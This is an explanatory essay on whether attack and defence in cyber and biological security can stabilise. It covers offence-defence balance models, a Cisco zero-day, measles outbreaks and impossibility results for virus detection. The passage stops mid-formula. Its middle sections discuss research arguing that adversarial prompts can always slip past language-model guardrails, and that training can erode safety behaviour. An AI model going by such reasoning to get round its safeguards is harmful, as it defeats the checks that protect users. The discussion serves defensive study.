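# Can attack and defence in cyber and biological threats reach a stable state, and can the risk of catastrophe be driven toward zero?

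## What would it mean for attack and defence to reach a stable state?

Computer security protects programs, networks and data against people who want to steal, spy or destroy. Biosecurity protects populations against dangerous pathogens, whether an outbreak begins naturally, by accident or through deliberate release. In both fields, a new method of attack prompts a new defence, and attackers then look for a way around it. Researchers disagree about where this leads. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part arises because people use "stable" for several different outcomes and are unclear about which quantity is supposed to be getting better or worse.

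### A software flaw and a measles outbreak

Cisco sells software that companies use to manage the network connections between their offices. One of these products, the Catalyst SD-WAN Controller, had a flaw that let outsiders take control of it. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, found evidence that attackers had been using the flaw since at least 2023. Until Cisco learned of it, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning one that an attacker knows about and the software's maker does not. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, reported it to Cisco, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers abused Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 to gain full admin control*. Cisco released a patch that removed the flaw on 25 February 2026, according to Decipher's *Cisco, NSA Warn of Attacks Targeting Catalyst SD-WAN Zero Day* (2026). Customers who installed the patch could no longer be attacked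 through that flaw, but they still had to check whether someone had already broken in. About a week later, Cisco announced that attackers had exploited two more flaws in its SD-WAN software, according to the security company Tenable.

A measles outbreak in South Carolina followed a similar course, with a virus as the attacker. It began in October 2025 and infected 997 people, with more than 650 of those cases confirmed in January, according to WTOP News' *South Carolina’s measles outbreak is over after sickening nearly 1,000 people* (2026). Health workers quarantined 874 students. Clinics and pharmacies gave nearly 82,000 doses of measles vaccine between October and March, over 30% more than a year earlier, and vaccinations rose by 94% in the county at the centre of the outbreak. The state declared the outbreak over in late April 2026, after 42 days without a new case. Brannon Traxler, the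 health department's chief medical officer, thought the vaccinations had helped, but also that there may have been few people left to infect.

An outbreak grows when its reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, is above 1, and shrinks when it is below 1. *United States and Mexico Lose Measles Elimination Status Amid Continued Outbreaks* (Texas Border Business, 2026) cites Pan American Health Organization figures showing that one person with measles can infect up to 18 others who have no immunity. If people mix evenly and 95% are immune, that person infects at most 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. *South Carolina's measles outbreak is over* (KIOS, 2026) reports that 92.5% of American kindergartners had the vaccine in the 2024–25 school year. Even if the vaccine worked for all of them, one infected person could infect up to 18 × 0.075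 = 1.35 others at that level of coverage, which is enough for an outbreak to grow.

Traxler warned that pockets of people without immunity remained in South Carolina after the measles outbreak ended. Their danger is an example of residual risk, the risk that remains after all defences have been counted. Measles spreads without anyone directing it, but public health becomes a contest when someone attacks with a pathogen, because the attacker can choose the pathogen, the place and the moment.

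### The offence-defence balance

Whether attack or defence is easier is usually called the offence-defence balance, a term from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic form in 1978. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, find two measures in his article: how far money spent on attack goes against money spent on defence, and how much a side gains by moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the gain from moving first should be treated separately. They defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

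Sean Lynn-Jones gave an example in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defence, the balance is 3:1. A higher first number favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this wording relies on an unstated assumption that the ratio is the same at every scale, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoided the assumption by defining the ratio at a particular level of defence spending, so it can change as the defender spends more.

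The concept of an offence-defence balance can be applied to computers and pathogens, as well as armies, with little more than a change of vocabulary. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations whose computer security lags behind, uses the term for the comparative investment each side needs to win. However, attacks often succeed only partly. An intruder may reach only some of a company's machines, and a pathogen may infect a town but not a country. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore use a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests. The offence-defence balance is then how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given degree of success.

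Any offence-defence ratio depends on the attacker's goal, the form of the attack and the actors involved, so no single number describes a whole field. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore suggest speaking of "an" offence-defence balance more often than "the" balance.

The goal matters because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* examines Stuxnet, a cyber operation against Iran, and concludes that the attacker's advantages decline when the target is physical infrastructure rather than an information network. The form of attack also matters. A measles vaccine does not protect against influenza, and a patch does not stop an intruder who has stolen an employee's password. The actors matter too. In a later exchange on H-Diplo, a scholarly network, Slayton attributed offensive or defensive advantage to adversaries' relative skill at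 managing complex technology and the relative complexity of their goals. The balance therefore depends on both the attacker and the defender, and the ratio may be very different for a large bank and a rural clinic facing the same criminals.

A general judgement about whether offence or defence has the advantage in a field could be right on average but wrong for a particular hospital, pathogen or attacker. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars appear to lean toward an advantage for offence in computer security but have reached no consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity.

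### Four conditions that go by the name "stable"

A stable state is a condition to which the contest between attack and defence returns after a disturbance. It can be a bad condition, and may include regular losses. At least four different conditions fit the everyday use of "stable".

In the most demanding sense of a stable state, attack is impossible. This happens on a small scale when a working patch stops anyone from using a flaw on one machine. For a whole system to reach that state, it would need to have no other flaws and no employee who could be tricked or bribed. Population immunity gives weaker protection. When 95% of people are immune to measles, a traveller can still bring in the virus and infect a child, but sustained spread is very difficult.

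A more modest condition is that losses continue at a steady level. Measles in the United States met this condition for most of the period after 2000, when the country eliminated the disease, meaning that no single chain of infection lasted a year. Officials usually recorded fewer than 200 cases annually, most of them linked to international travel, according to Gulf News' *Measles is no longer considered 'eliminated' in the US and Mexico*. New cases kept arriving, but the chains of infection died out. Then vaccination rates fell. The United States recorded 2,288 cases in 2025, and the total for 2025 and 2026 had passed 7,000 by November 2026, when PAHO announced that the country had lost its elimination status. The steady level had depended on continuous vaccination, and cases stopped returning to it when vaccination declined.

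Attack may also remain possible but become unprofitable. If a break-in costs a criminal $50,000 and brings in $40,000 on average, a criminal seeking profit has no reason to attempt it, even if the defences can be breached. This fits Slayton's argument that any measure of the balance between attack and defence must count the value of an operation as well as its cost. This stability can end abruptly. If better tools cut the cost of the break-in to $30,000, every criminal who stayed away because it was unprofitable gains a reason to attack at the same time. Unprofitability also does not restrain an attacker who wants destruction for its own sake.

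Finally, the advantage may swing back and forth within limits. Intruders had the advantage over Cisco's customers from 2023 until the patch of February 2026. The defenders then recovered, but within about a week other flaws needed attention. A company can live with such a cycle for decades if it loses only some data and money in each swing. The size of the swings matters most, because if the worst point of a single cycle could kill millions of people, the defender's later recovery would be little comfort.

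### The balance, the yearly harm and the probability of catastrophe

The balance between attack and defence is a ratio of investments. The yearly harm is the financial loss, illness or death that attacks or outbreaks cause in a given year. The probability of catastrophe is the chance of an event with losses far outside the ordinary range. The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in a given year, given that none has happened before.

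The balance between attack and defence does not alone determine the risk of harm, though people often treat the two as one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that harms become less likely and less severe when the balance shifts toward defence. That is reasonable so long as the number of attackers, their aims and the stakes stay the same, but often they do not. Garfinkel and Dafoe list ways in which a technology can alter threats without shifting the balance, such as by changing how likely a conflict is to escalate. Even between two states with fixed aims, a shift toward defence does not always improve welfare. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, but as the advantage moves toward offence, their welfare falls and then partly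 recovers. A shift toward offence from the middle of the range can therefore leave both states better off.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose a defender spends $1 million on each target whose loss would be catastrophic, and an attacker must spend $3 million for a one-in-ten chance of success. One hundred people in the world can raise that sum and have the skill to use it, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the attempt in any year. Ordinary theft costs society $100 million a year. Over the next decade, better tools halve costs for both attackers and defenders, while the police and the banks keep theft at the same level.

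| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's spending per target | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Attacker's cost for a one-in-ten chance | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Offence-defence balance | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Yearly harm from ordinary theft | $100 million | $100 million |
| People able to attempt a catastrophic attack | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe in the year | about 0.1% | about 1% |

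The last row is the number of people multiplied by the two fractions. At the start it is 100 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. Ten years later there are 1,000 people and the fractions are the same, so it is roughly one in a hundred. The balance between attack and defence has not changed, because both costs fell together, and neither has the recorded harm. But an attack has become cheaper in absolute terms, so more people can afford one. An official who watched only the ratio and the annual losses would report a stable situation while the danger grew tenfold. The official might not discover the mistake for years, because even at a 1% annual risk there is about a 90% chance that a decade passes without catastrophe.

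How well this describes the real world depends mostly on the row that counts capable people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a reason to expect that number to grow in computer security. It argues that automation and easier access make possible complete attacks that once required teams of skilled people. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that there are more software flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If a shortage of attackers helps keep losses down, losses can rise without any change in the software. However, the example assumes that newcomers are as likely to attempt a catastrophe as the original hundred, and they may not be. If they were one-tenth as likely, the total would not quite double, and better detection of preparations could cancel that increase.

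A rise in yearly harm can also mislead, because the risk of catastrophe may not have risen with it. Ten people died of measles in the United States in 2026 up to mid-November, the highest toll in more than three decades according to Gulf News. Those deaths are a serious failure of public health, but they have almost no bearing on how likely someone is to release a pathogen to which nobody is immune.

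These distinctions leave two questions. The first is whether the contest between attack and defence can settle into any of the four stable conditions, or whether attackers hold a structural advantage, meaning one that comes from how the domain works and persists when both sides have equal skill and money. The second is whether the hazard rate can fall far enough, and fast enough, to keep the total risk of catastrophe low over the long run.

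## Can a defender ever be invincible?

Writers on security often state flatly that no defender will ever be invincible. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, call absolute security "neither achievable nor economically sustainable" and want engineers to build systems that keep working under attack and recover afterwards. The usual argument has three premises: an attacker needs only one way in, no fixed set of defences covers every attack, and perfect protection costs more than it is worth. If all three held regardless of each side's skill and money, attackers would have a structural advantage. But each premise is true only in a narrower form than the one stated here.

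### One way in

The attack surface is the set of all points at which someone can attack a system or a population. For a company, it includes every program that accepts data from outside, every employee's account and every device on the network. Suppose there are 1,000 such points, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being open to an intruder. The chance that all of them are closed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 63%. Making every point ten times safer cuts that chance to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% if the company also grows to 10,000 points.

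Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* makes a version of this argument about knowledge of attack methods. A strong defender has blocked a million methods, while a weak attacker knows only a thousand. The attacker can still get in if the defender has missed any of those thousand. If the million make up 99.9% of all possible methods and the attacker's thousand are a random sample, the chance of this is again 63%. If the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the chance is zero.

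However, finding a way in is only the start of most attacks. An intruder may also have to get past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, gain wider access, move to other machines and send data out unnoticed. If an attack takes eight steps, the intruder passes each one undetected 70% of the time, and the defender needs to detect only one to stop the attack, then the attack succeeds with probability 0.7^8, or about 6%.

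The attacker can try again, which weakens the reply. At 6% per attempt, twelve attempts give roughly an even chance of success, and fifty give about 95%. These figures assume the defender learns nothing from the failures. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that an attacker loses little from a failed campaign unless it exposes their techniques or infrastructure. If each failure does expose something that lets the defender cut the attacker's pass rate at every step by ten percentage points, the chance of success is 5.8% on the first attempt, 1.7% on the second and 0.4% on the third. The overall chance of success then stays below 8% however many attempts the attacker makes.

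Some attacks also need very few steps. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that many websites used, let outsiders read other users' private information directly from a server. The server had to be open to the public to do its job, so few other defences could block the attack. Multiplying the probabilities of the eight steps also assumes that the layers fail independently, but one stolen administrator's password may get an intruder past several of them.

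The one-way-in argument therefore shows that a large attack surface will usually have an opening somewhere. Whether that opening is enough for an attack to succeed depends on what lies behind it and on what the defender learns from each attempt.

### No fixed defence covers every attack

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) showed that no checker can examine every program and stop the harmful ones without error, so a defender cannot count on one to avoid these odds. By a virus, Cohen meant a program that alters other programs so that they carry a copy of it, which may differ from the original.

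The proof works by contradiction, and *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives the short program it relies on. Suppose someone has a detector that correctly labels every program as a virus or not a virus. A programmer can then write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the label implies. If the label is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the label is "not a virus", it infects other files, so it is one. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

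Cohen also worked out that a virus can spread everywhere only if users share information, recipients can pass it on, and a computer can treat any data as a program. Removing any of these conditions protects the system but makes it less useful. Without sharing, for example, nobody benefits from anyone else's work. Cohen considered combining two existing sets of military-style access rules, one to protect secrets and one to keep out untrusted data. If both use the same boundaries, viruses cannot cross them, but no user can write a program that everyone can use. He concluded that isolation was the only policy that anyone could prove safe at the time.

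Undecidability rules out a checker that never makes mistakes, but not one that errs only by blocking safe programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes this distinction for guardrails, which are checks between an AI system and the computer on which it acts. A guardrail is "sound" if it blocks every dangerous program and "complete" if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both, and no finite list of forbidden programs can even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. But a guardrail that blocks everything is trivially sound, and a list of permitted programs can be sound if it is short enough for someone to have verified each entry.

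*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines how much room that leaves. It considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program will ever perform a forbidden action. Watching the program can reveal a violation but can't, in any finite time, rule out a later one. One example program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. A time limit on the program makes the question answerable in principle, but a checker that is always right must then run some programs for almost the whole limit.

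Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can still be useful if it keeps a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and leaves uncertain programs off the list. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper. Attackers do build such programs, but a cautious gatekeeper can refuse the Goldbach program without knowing whether it is dangerous. The defender loses some harmless programs this way, though the loss may be small. This fits Evans's view in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) that the impossibility results are a reason to redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

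*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends the impossibility argument to language models. Companies set guardrails to block certain prompts, the text users send to a model, and attackers try to word forbidden requests to get through. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

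His proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text, but only finitely many programs of length n or less. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. If a checker could confirm it for even one of them, a short program could search through all prompts and all proofs and output the first prompt for which the checker confirmed the statement. When n is large, that program would be much shorter than n, yet it would output the prompt, so the statement would be false. The checker can therefore never confirm it.

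Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but his proof does not establish this. The checker cannot confirm a truth about the length of the programs that produce a prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that rejected all input would block every prompt, though it would be useless. Vassilev's practical observations are better supported. Language is ambiguous, so the same request can take endless forms. Real models limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is far too large to test them all. He also cites findings from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. He advises continually searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the rules, since his theorem gives attackers no method for finding them.

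### Defences that change

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, start from that advice. They accept for the sake of argument that every fixed defence misses something, and ask what happens when the defender keeps finding and repairing whatever it missed. Their model proceeds in rounds and makes three assumptions:

- In every round, each attack that is still open has at least some minimum chance, ε, of discovery by the defender, whatever has happened before.
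- When the defender discovers an open attack, the repair works by the next round.
- Repairs last, so later updates never reopen an attack.

An open attack survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. If the attack surface consists of N possible attacks, the probability that at least one is still open after t rounds is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities, and therefore at most N(1 − ε)^t. This bound shrinks toward zero as t grows, so the defender eventually closes every attack on a finite surface with probability 1.

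The bound depends much more on how hard the hardest attack is to find than on the number of entry points, the basis of the one-way-in argument. If there are a million possible attacks, each with at least a 1% chance of discovery per round, about 1,840 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that none remains. At one round a day, that takes roughly five years. A surface a thousand times larger adds only about 690 rounds. But if the minimum chance of discovery is 0.01% instead of 1%, the bound gives the same confidence only after some 500 years.

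A defender can block every attack much sooner if each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan compare this approach with repairing one attack at a time, when each round tests one attack at random. With 1,000 attacks in ten equal families, their formulas give an average of about 7,500 rounds for individual repairs and 29 for family repairs. If some repairs fail, the defender takes longer but still finishes, as long as the failures do not undo earlier protection and each new attempt has a reasonable chance of working.

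A finite attack surface is a reasonable assumption for a program that nobody changes, but most systems gain new features and connections, and each addition may allow attacks that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result for a growing surface: if the defender always has some chance of finding each attack once it becomes possible, then the defender eventually closes each one for good. They illustrate the difference with an endless list of attacks, of which the defence covers one more in each round. Every attack is eventually closed, but the defence never covers the whole list. After round 100, it covers the first 100 attacks and attack 101 is still open; the next round closes attack 101, but attack 102 is still open.

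This is also how Majumdar and Chavan answer Vassilev. Every defence in the sequence is incomplete, as he claims of any fixed set of guardrails, but the gap changes from one defence to the next, so an attacker who found the last one has to search again.

The mathematical result holds if its assumptions do, so the dispute is about the assumptions. The assumption that repairs last is already doubtful for AI models, because further training can weaken safety behaviour learned earlier. It also fails in public health, as it did with measles in the United States when vaccination declined. The assumption that every remaining attack has a chance of being discovered is harder to check. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that a more varied set of tests does not prove it, and an attack that no tester would think of has no such chance. The bug records of long-lived programs, such as the Firefox browser and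 the file-transfer tool curl, are one way to check whether the number of flaws shrinks.

Defenders sometimes learn of an attack because someone has used it. That discovery can prevent a second attack of the same kind, but the theorems don't guarantee protection against the harm done by the first, which could itself be the catastrophe.

### Perfect protection does not pay

Even a defender who could close every opening might not choose to pay for it. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard model of this choice. A firm faces a known chance of attack and would lose a known sum if an attack succeeded. Money spent on security lowers the probability of a breach, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should spend until the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

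Suppose an attack is certain to come, a breach would cost $1 million, and the attack succeeds half the time if the firm spends nothing extra. The expected loss is $500,000. Suppose spending $z$ divides the probability of a breach by 1 + z/100,000, so that the first $100,000 halves it. The firm then minimizes the total of spending and expected loss by spending about $124,000, which leaves a 22% chance of a breach. Bringing that chance down to 1% would cost $4.9 million, nearly five times what a breach would cost. Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad classes of such formulas, the best budget never exceeds 37% of the expected loss with no extra spending. They also found that a firm may do best to spend little on its most vulnerable information if protecting it is very expensive.

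Gordon and Loeb assume from the start that no finite sum makes vulnerable information perfectly safe, so their model is not evidence that perfect security is impossible. They describe an exception, a computer in concrete thirty feet underground, which is invulnerable but useless to its owner. Their advice to stop spending early also has limits. The model excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because a decision-maker facing ruin will not weigh a small chance of it like an ordinary business cost. It also assumes that the firm can change its own vulnerability but not the chance of an attack.

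Majumdar and Chavan relax that last restriction with a Stackelberg game, a model in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender chooses the rate m at which it discovers flaws and the rate μ at which it repairs the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. If the attacker finds a flaw first, it earns v per unit of time until the defender repairs the damage. For each unit of search effort, the attacker pays c and finds flaws at rate r.

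The attacker's first bit of effort looking for flaws yields an expected gain of vr/(mμ) per unit. If that is no more than c, the attacker does best to make no effort. The defender therefore deters the attack once mμ reaches vr/c, even if all the flaws remain.

In the game's illustrative baseline, m, μ, r and c are all 1 and v is 4. The threshold is 4, the product of the defender's rates is 1, and a break-in occurs half the time. If the defender doubles both rates, the product reaches 4 and the attacks stop. Suppose the defender loses 8 per unit of time after a break-in, an extra unit of discovery costs 1.5, and an extra unit of repair speed costs 2. Doing nothing then costs the defender 4 on average, while the cheapest way to deter the attacker costs about 3.4. Improving both rates somewhat and accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in costs about 3.0, including the expected losses. So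 a defender who can afford to stop all attacks is sometimes better off tolerating some.

### What survives of the claim

"No defender will ever be invincible" can mean that no defender will ever be literally invincible, that none will ever be good enough to stop a given attacker, or that none will ever be good enough to stop all attackers for all time.

No defender can make a large system invincible if it runs new programs, accepts input from strangers and keeps changing. Some small or closed systems can be invincible, at least in a limited sense. A virus from outside cannot reach a computer that never accepts outside data, and engineers can prove certain security properties of some programs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that AI might help defenders make a larger share of systems provably secure, which would leave even a superhuman attacker with fewer openings.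 But such a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and it does not cover the people who use the system.

A defence can be adequate against a given attacker even if all three premises hold. A criminal gang has a limited budget and set of methods, and it gives up when attacks cost too much. A long chain of defences can make its success unlikely, and fast discovery and repair can make its attacks unprofitable. But the defence is only sure to remain adequate while the attacker stays the same. In the Stackelberg game, a defender who doubles both rates just reaches the threshold at which attacks stop. If better tools then halve the attacker's costs, the threshold rises from 4 to 8, attacks resume, and the chance of a break-in rises from zero to 29%.

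The game also assumes that the attacker profits for as long as the break-in lasts, which fits theft and spying. But someone who wants to destroy a power station or release a pathogen may achieve their whole aim as soon as they break in. In that case, repair speed no longer affects whether the attacker is deterred, and the defender has to rely on finding the weakness first.

Adequacy against all attackers for all time is the hardest standard, and a defender can fail to meet it even by eventually closing every opening. Suppose ten new openings appear each year, the defender eventually closes them all, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one first. The chance of at least one successful attack is then about 10% in a year and 95% over thirty years. To keep the total risk low indefinitely, the defender would have to keep making dangerous openings rarer or keep getting better at finding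 them first. The impossibility results do not rule this out. Whether it happens depends partly on how attackers' and defenders' abilities grow relative to each other.

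## Who gains when both sides grow stronger?

If a software company and the criminals who attack it both double their search for flaws, the ratio of their efforts stays the same, but the number of usable attacks may rise or fall. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, growth on both sides helps the attacker when both are searching little, and helps the defender once both are searching a lot. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. This pattern depends on assumptions that fit some kinds of attack much better than others.

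### Two measures of the balance

In symbols, the contest success function is:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Either can be measured in money or as a count of capabilities, such as armoured divisions. S is the attacker's success, which can be any outcome that matters to the attacker, such as the area of land captured or the number of flaws available to exploit.

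Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures of the balance from this function. "Ratio-for-success" is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment the attacker needs to reach a chosen level of success. If the defender spends $3 million and the attacker needs only $1 million, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio favours the attacker, unlike Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio, where a higher number favours the defender. "Success-from-a-ratio" is the attacker's expected success at each scale of investment when the ratio of the two investments is fixed.

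Both measures can change as the defender invests more. A wall along half a border achieves little, because an army can walk round it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its attack to take advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

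### Searching for the same flaws

The software model starts with N flaws that neither side knows about. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until none remain, so the attacker finds min(N, A) flaws. The defender finds min(N, D) flaws and fixes them. If the two searches are independent, each flaw that the attacker finds has a chance of (N − min(N, D))/N of being one that the defender missed. Multiplying the two gives the number of zero-days the attacker can expect:

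expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort k on each side, this is k × (100 − k)/100.

| Effort on each side (k) | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* attributes this early advantage partly to the attacker's freedom to use any flaw the defender has not found and fixed. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. His argument holds in the model at low levels of effort, since a defender who has found 5 of the 100 flaws has removed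 only 5% of what the attacker will find. But a defender who has found 90 has removed 90%.

Ratio-for-success follows the same pattern. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs 2 units of effort against a defender who spends 50, a ratio of 25. Against a defender who spends 90, the attacker needs 10 units, and the ratio falls to 9. Once the defender spends 100, no amount of attacker effort is enough. Having more resources helps the attacker only until that point. With twice the defender's effort, the attacker can expect 50 zero-days when the defender spends 50, 10 when the defender spends 90, and none when the defender spends 100.

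### Four conditions

To find out where else the pattern should appear, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe an attack surface as a set of separate ways of attacking, each of which either side can cover to some degree. They give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern, although it can also arise without them:

- **Local defence superiority:** where the defender covers a way of attacking as fully as possible, the attacker gains almost nothing from it.
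- **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every way of attacking.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender somewhere, and to profit from it.
- **Aggregative success:** the whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Ground invasions meet all four in an idealised model. Suppose a front has ten points, at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With three units on each side, the defender has 0.3 at each point. The attacker sends a full unit to each of three points, loses twice the defender's strength (0.6) at each, and gets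 1.2 units through in total. With one unit on each side, only 0.8 gets through. With five on each side, the defender has 0.5 at each point and nothing gets through.

Missile attacks on a ship probably fail the saturation condition. If an attacker fires A missiles, a defender spreads D interceptors evenly among them, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the ship, then the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), as Garfinkel and Dafoe show. If P is 80%, Q is 50% and each missile faces one interceptor, ten missiles produce one expected hit and a hundred produce ten. Growth would start to help the defender only if there were enough interceptors in the air to block every path to the ship, but that many would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. Growth on both sides therefore seems likely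 to help the attacker at every scale.

Swarms of drones might behave differently, because defensive drones could hover over an area, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn. This makes saturation more plausible, but Garfinkel and Dafoe still consider it far from certain that growth would eventually favour the defence.

### How well does the model fit software?

Assuming that the two searches are independent favours the attacker. If both sides used the same tool and it found flaws in the same order, equal effort would leave no zero-days, however much effort each side made. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that automated tools might produce more overlap than human researchers do, which would help defenders. But better tools also act like extra effort on both sides, which helps attackers when effort is low, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. In the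 long run, they expect defenders to win if tools let defenders find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

Effort may also bring diminishing returns. If each unit of effort turns up one of the 100 flaws at random, including flaws the searcher already knows, then searchers spend more and more of their effort rediscovering known flaws. The expected number of zero-days still peaks at 25, but at an effort of about 69 on each side instead of 50. Cutting it to one takes an effort of about 460 instead of 99, and no finite effort brings it to exactly zero. Saturation therefore takes much more effort, but the number of zero-days still rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe also found when they relaxed the assumption of constant returns.

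A more basic objection is that defenders may have far more to find than attackers do. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, models attackers as facing a bounded search and defenders as facing a combinatorial problem. A breach requires only one working path, and a path works only if every step on it works. If an attack has three stages with ten openings at each, there are 1,000 possible paths. A defender who had to find and block each path separately would be far from saturation. But closing all ten openings at any one stage blocks all 1,000 paths, so the number of paths can greatly overstate the defender's work.

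The model also has only one round, in which each side searches once, so it cannot show who finds a flaw first or how long an attacker can use it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Their software model also leaves out new flaws that programmers might introduce during the contest.

### When new flaws keep arriving

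Suppose that each month programmers add b new flaws, and the defender finds and removes a fraction r of the existing ones. The total stops changing when removals equal additions, so it settles at b/r. With 20 new flaws a month and a removal rate of 10%, it settles at 200. If the defender raises the removal rate to 50%, the total falls to 40. If faster programming then triples new flaws to 60 a month, the total rises to 120.

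This state is stable because the stock returns to the same level after a disturbance. If a careless release adds 100 flaws to a stock of 40, the stock falls from 140 to 90, then 65, then about 53 over the next three months. But it never settles at zero while new flaws arrive.

Adding an attacker shows how growth on both sides plays out over time. Let the attacker and defender have the same monthly chance of finding each flaw, independently of each other, and assume that the defender fixes a flaw in time if both find it in the same month. With 20 new flaws a month, the contest settles at these levels:

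| Each side's monthly chance of finding a flaw | Flaws the defender has not found | Of these, flaws the attacker knows | New zero-days per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 13 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 22 | 2 | 1.8 |

Once the contest has settled, growth on both sides helps the defender at every level. The attacker's early advantage now appears during the transition. If both sides suddenly improve from 10% to 50%, the attacker gains about 26 zero-days in the first month, up from 9.5, because a large stock of flaws built up while the searches were weak. The figure then falls to about 12 in the second month and 8 in the third, and settles at 6.7.

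*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also predicts that AI tools that find flaws will make code much safer in the long run, after a rough transition. It expects the transition to be rough partly because publishing a patch can reveal the flaw to attackers before many users have installed it. The stock-and-flow model omits this delay because it assumes a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it.

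The defender's gain also depends on how many new flaws programmers produce. If better tools raise each side's monthly chance of finding a given flaw from 10% to 50%, but programmers also produce five times as many flaws, the stock of flaws stays at 200. The attacker then finds about 33 new zero-days a month instead of 9.5. Bug records can help show whether the discovery rate or the production rate is growing faster in real software.

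### When each side responds to the other

In these examples, each side's effort is simply given. In practice, a criminal may give up when defences improve, or invest in ways to defeat them. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, studies a contest in which the attacker chooses how much to invest in AI, a, and the defender does the same, d. His formula for the probability of a breach is easiest to read as odds:

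odds of a breach = baseline odds × h(a) / (1 + s × δ(a) × d)

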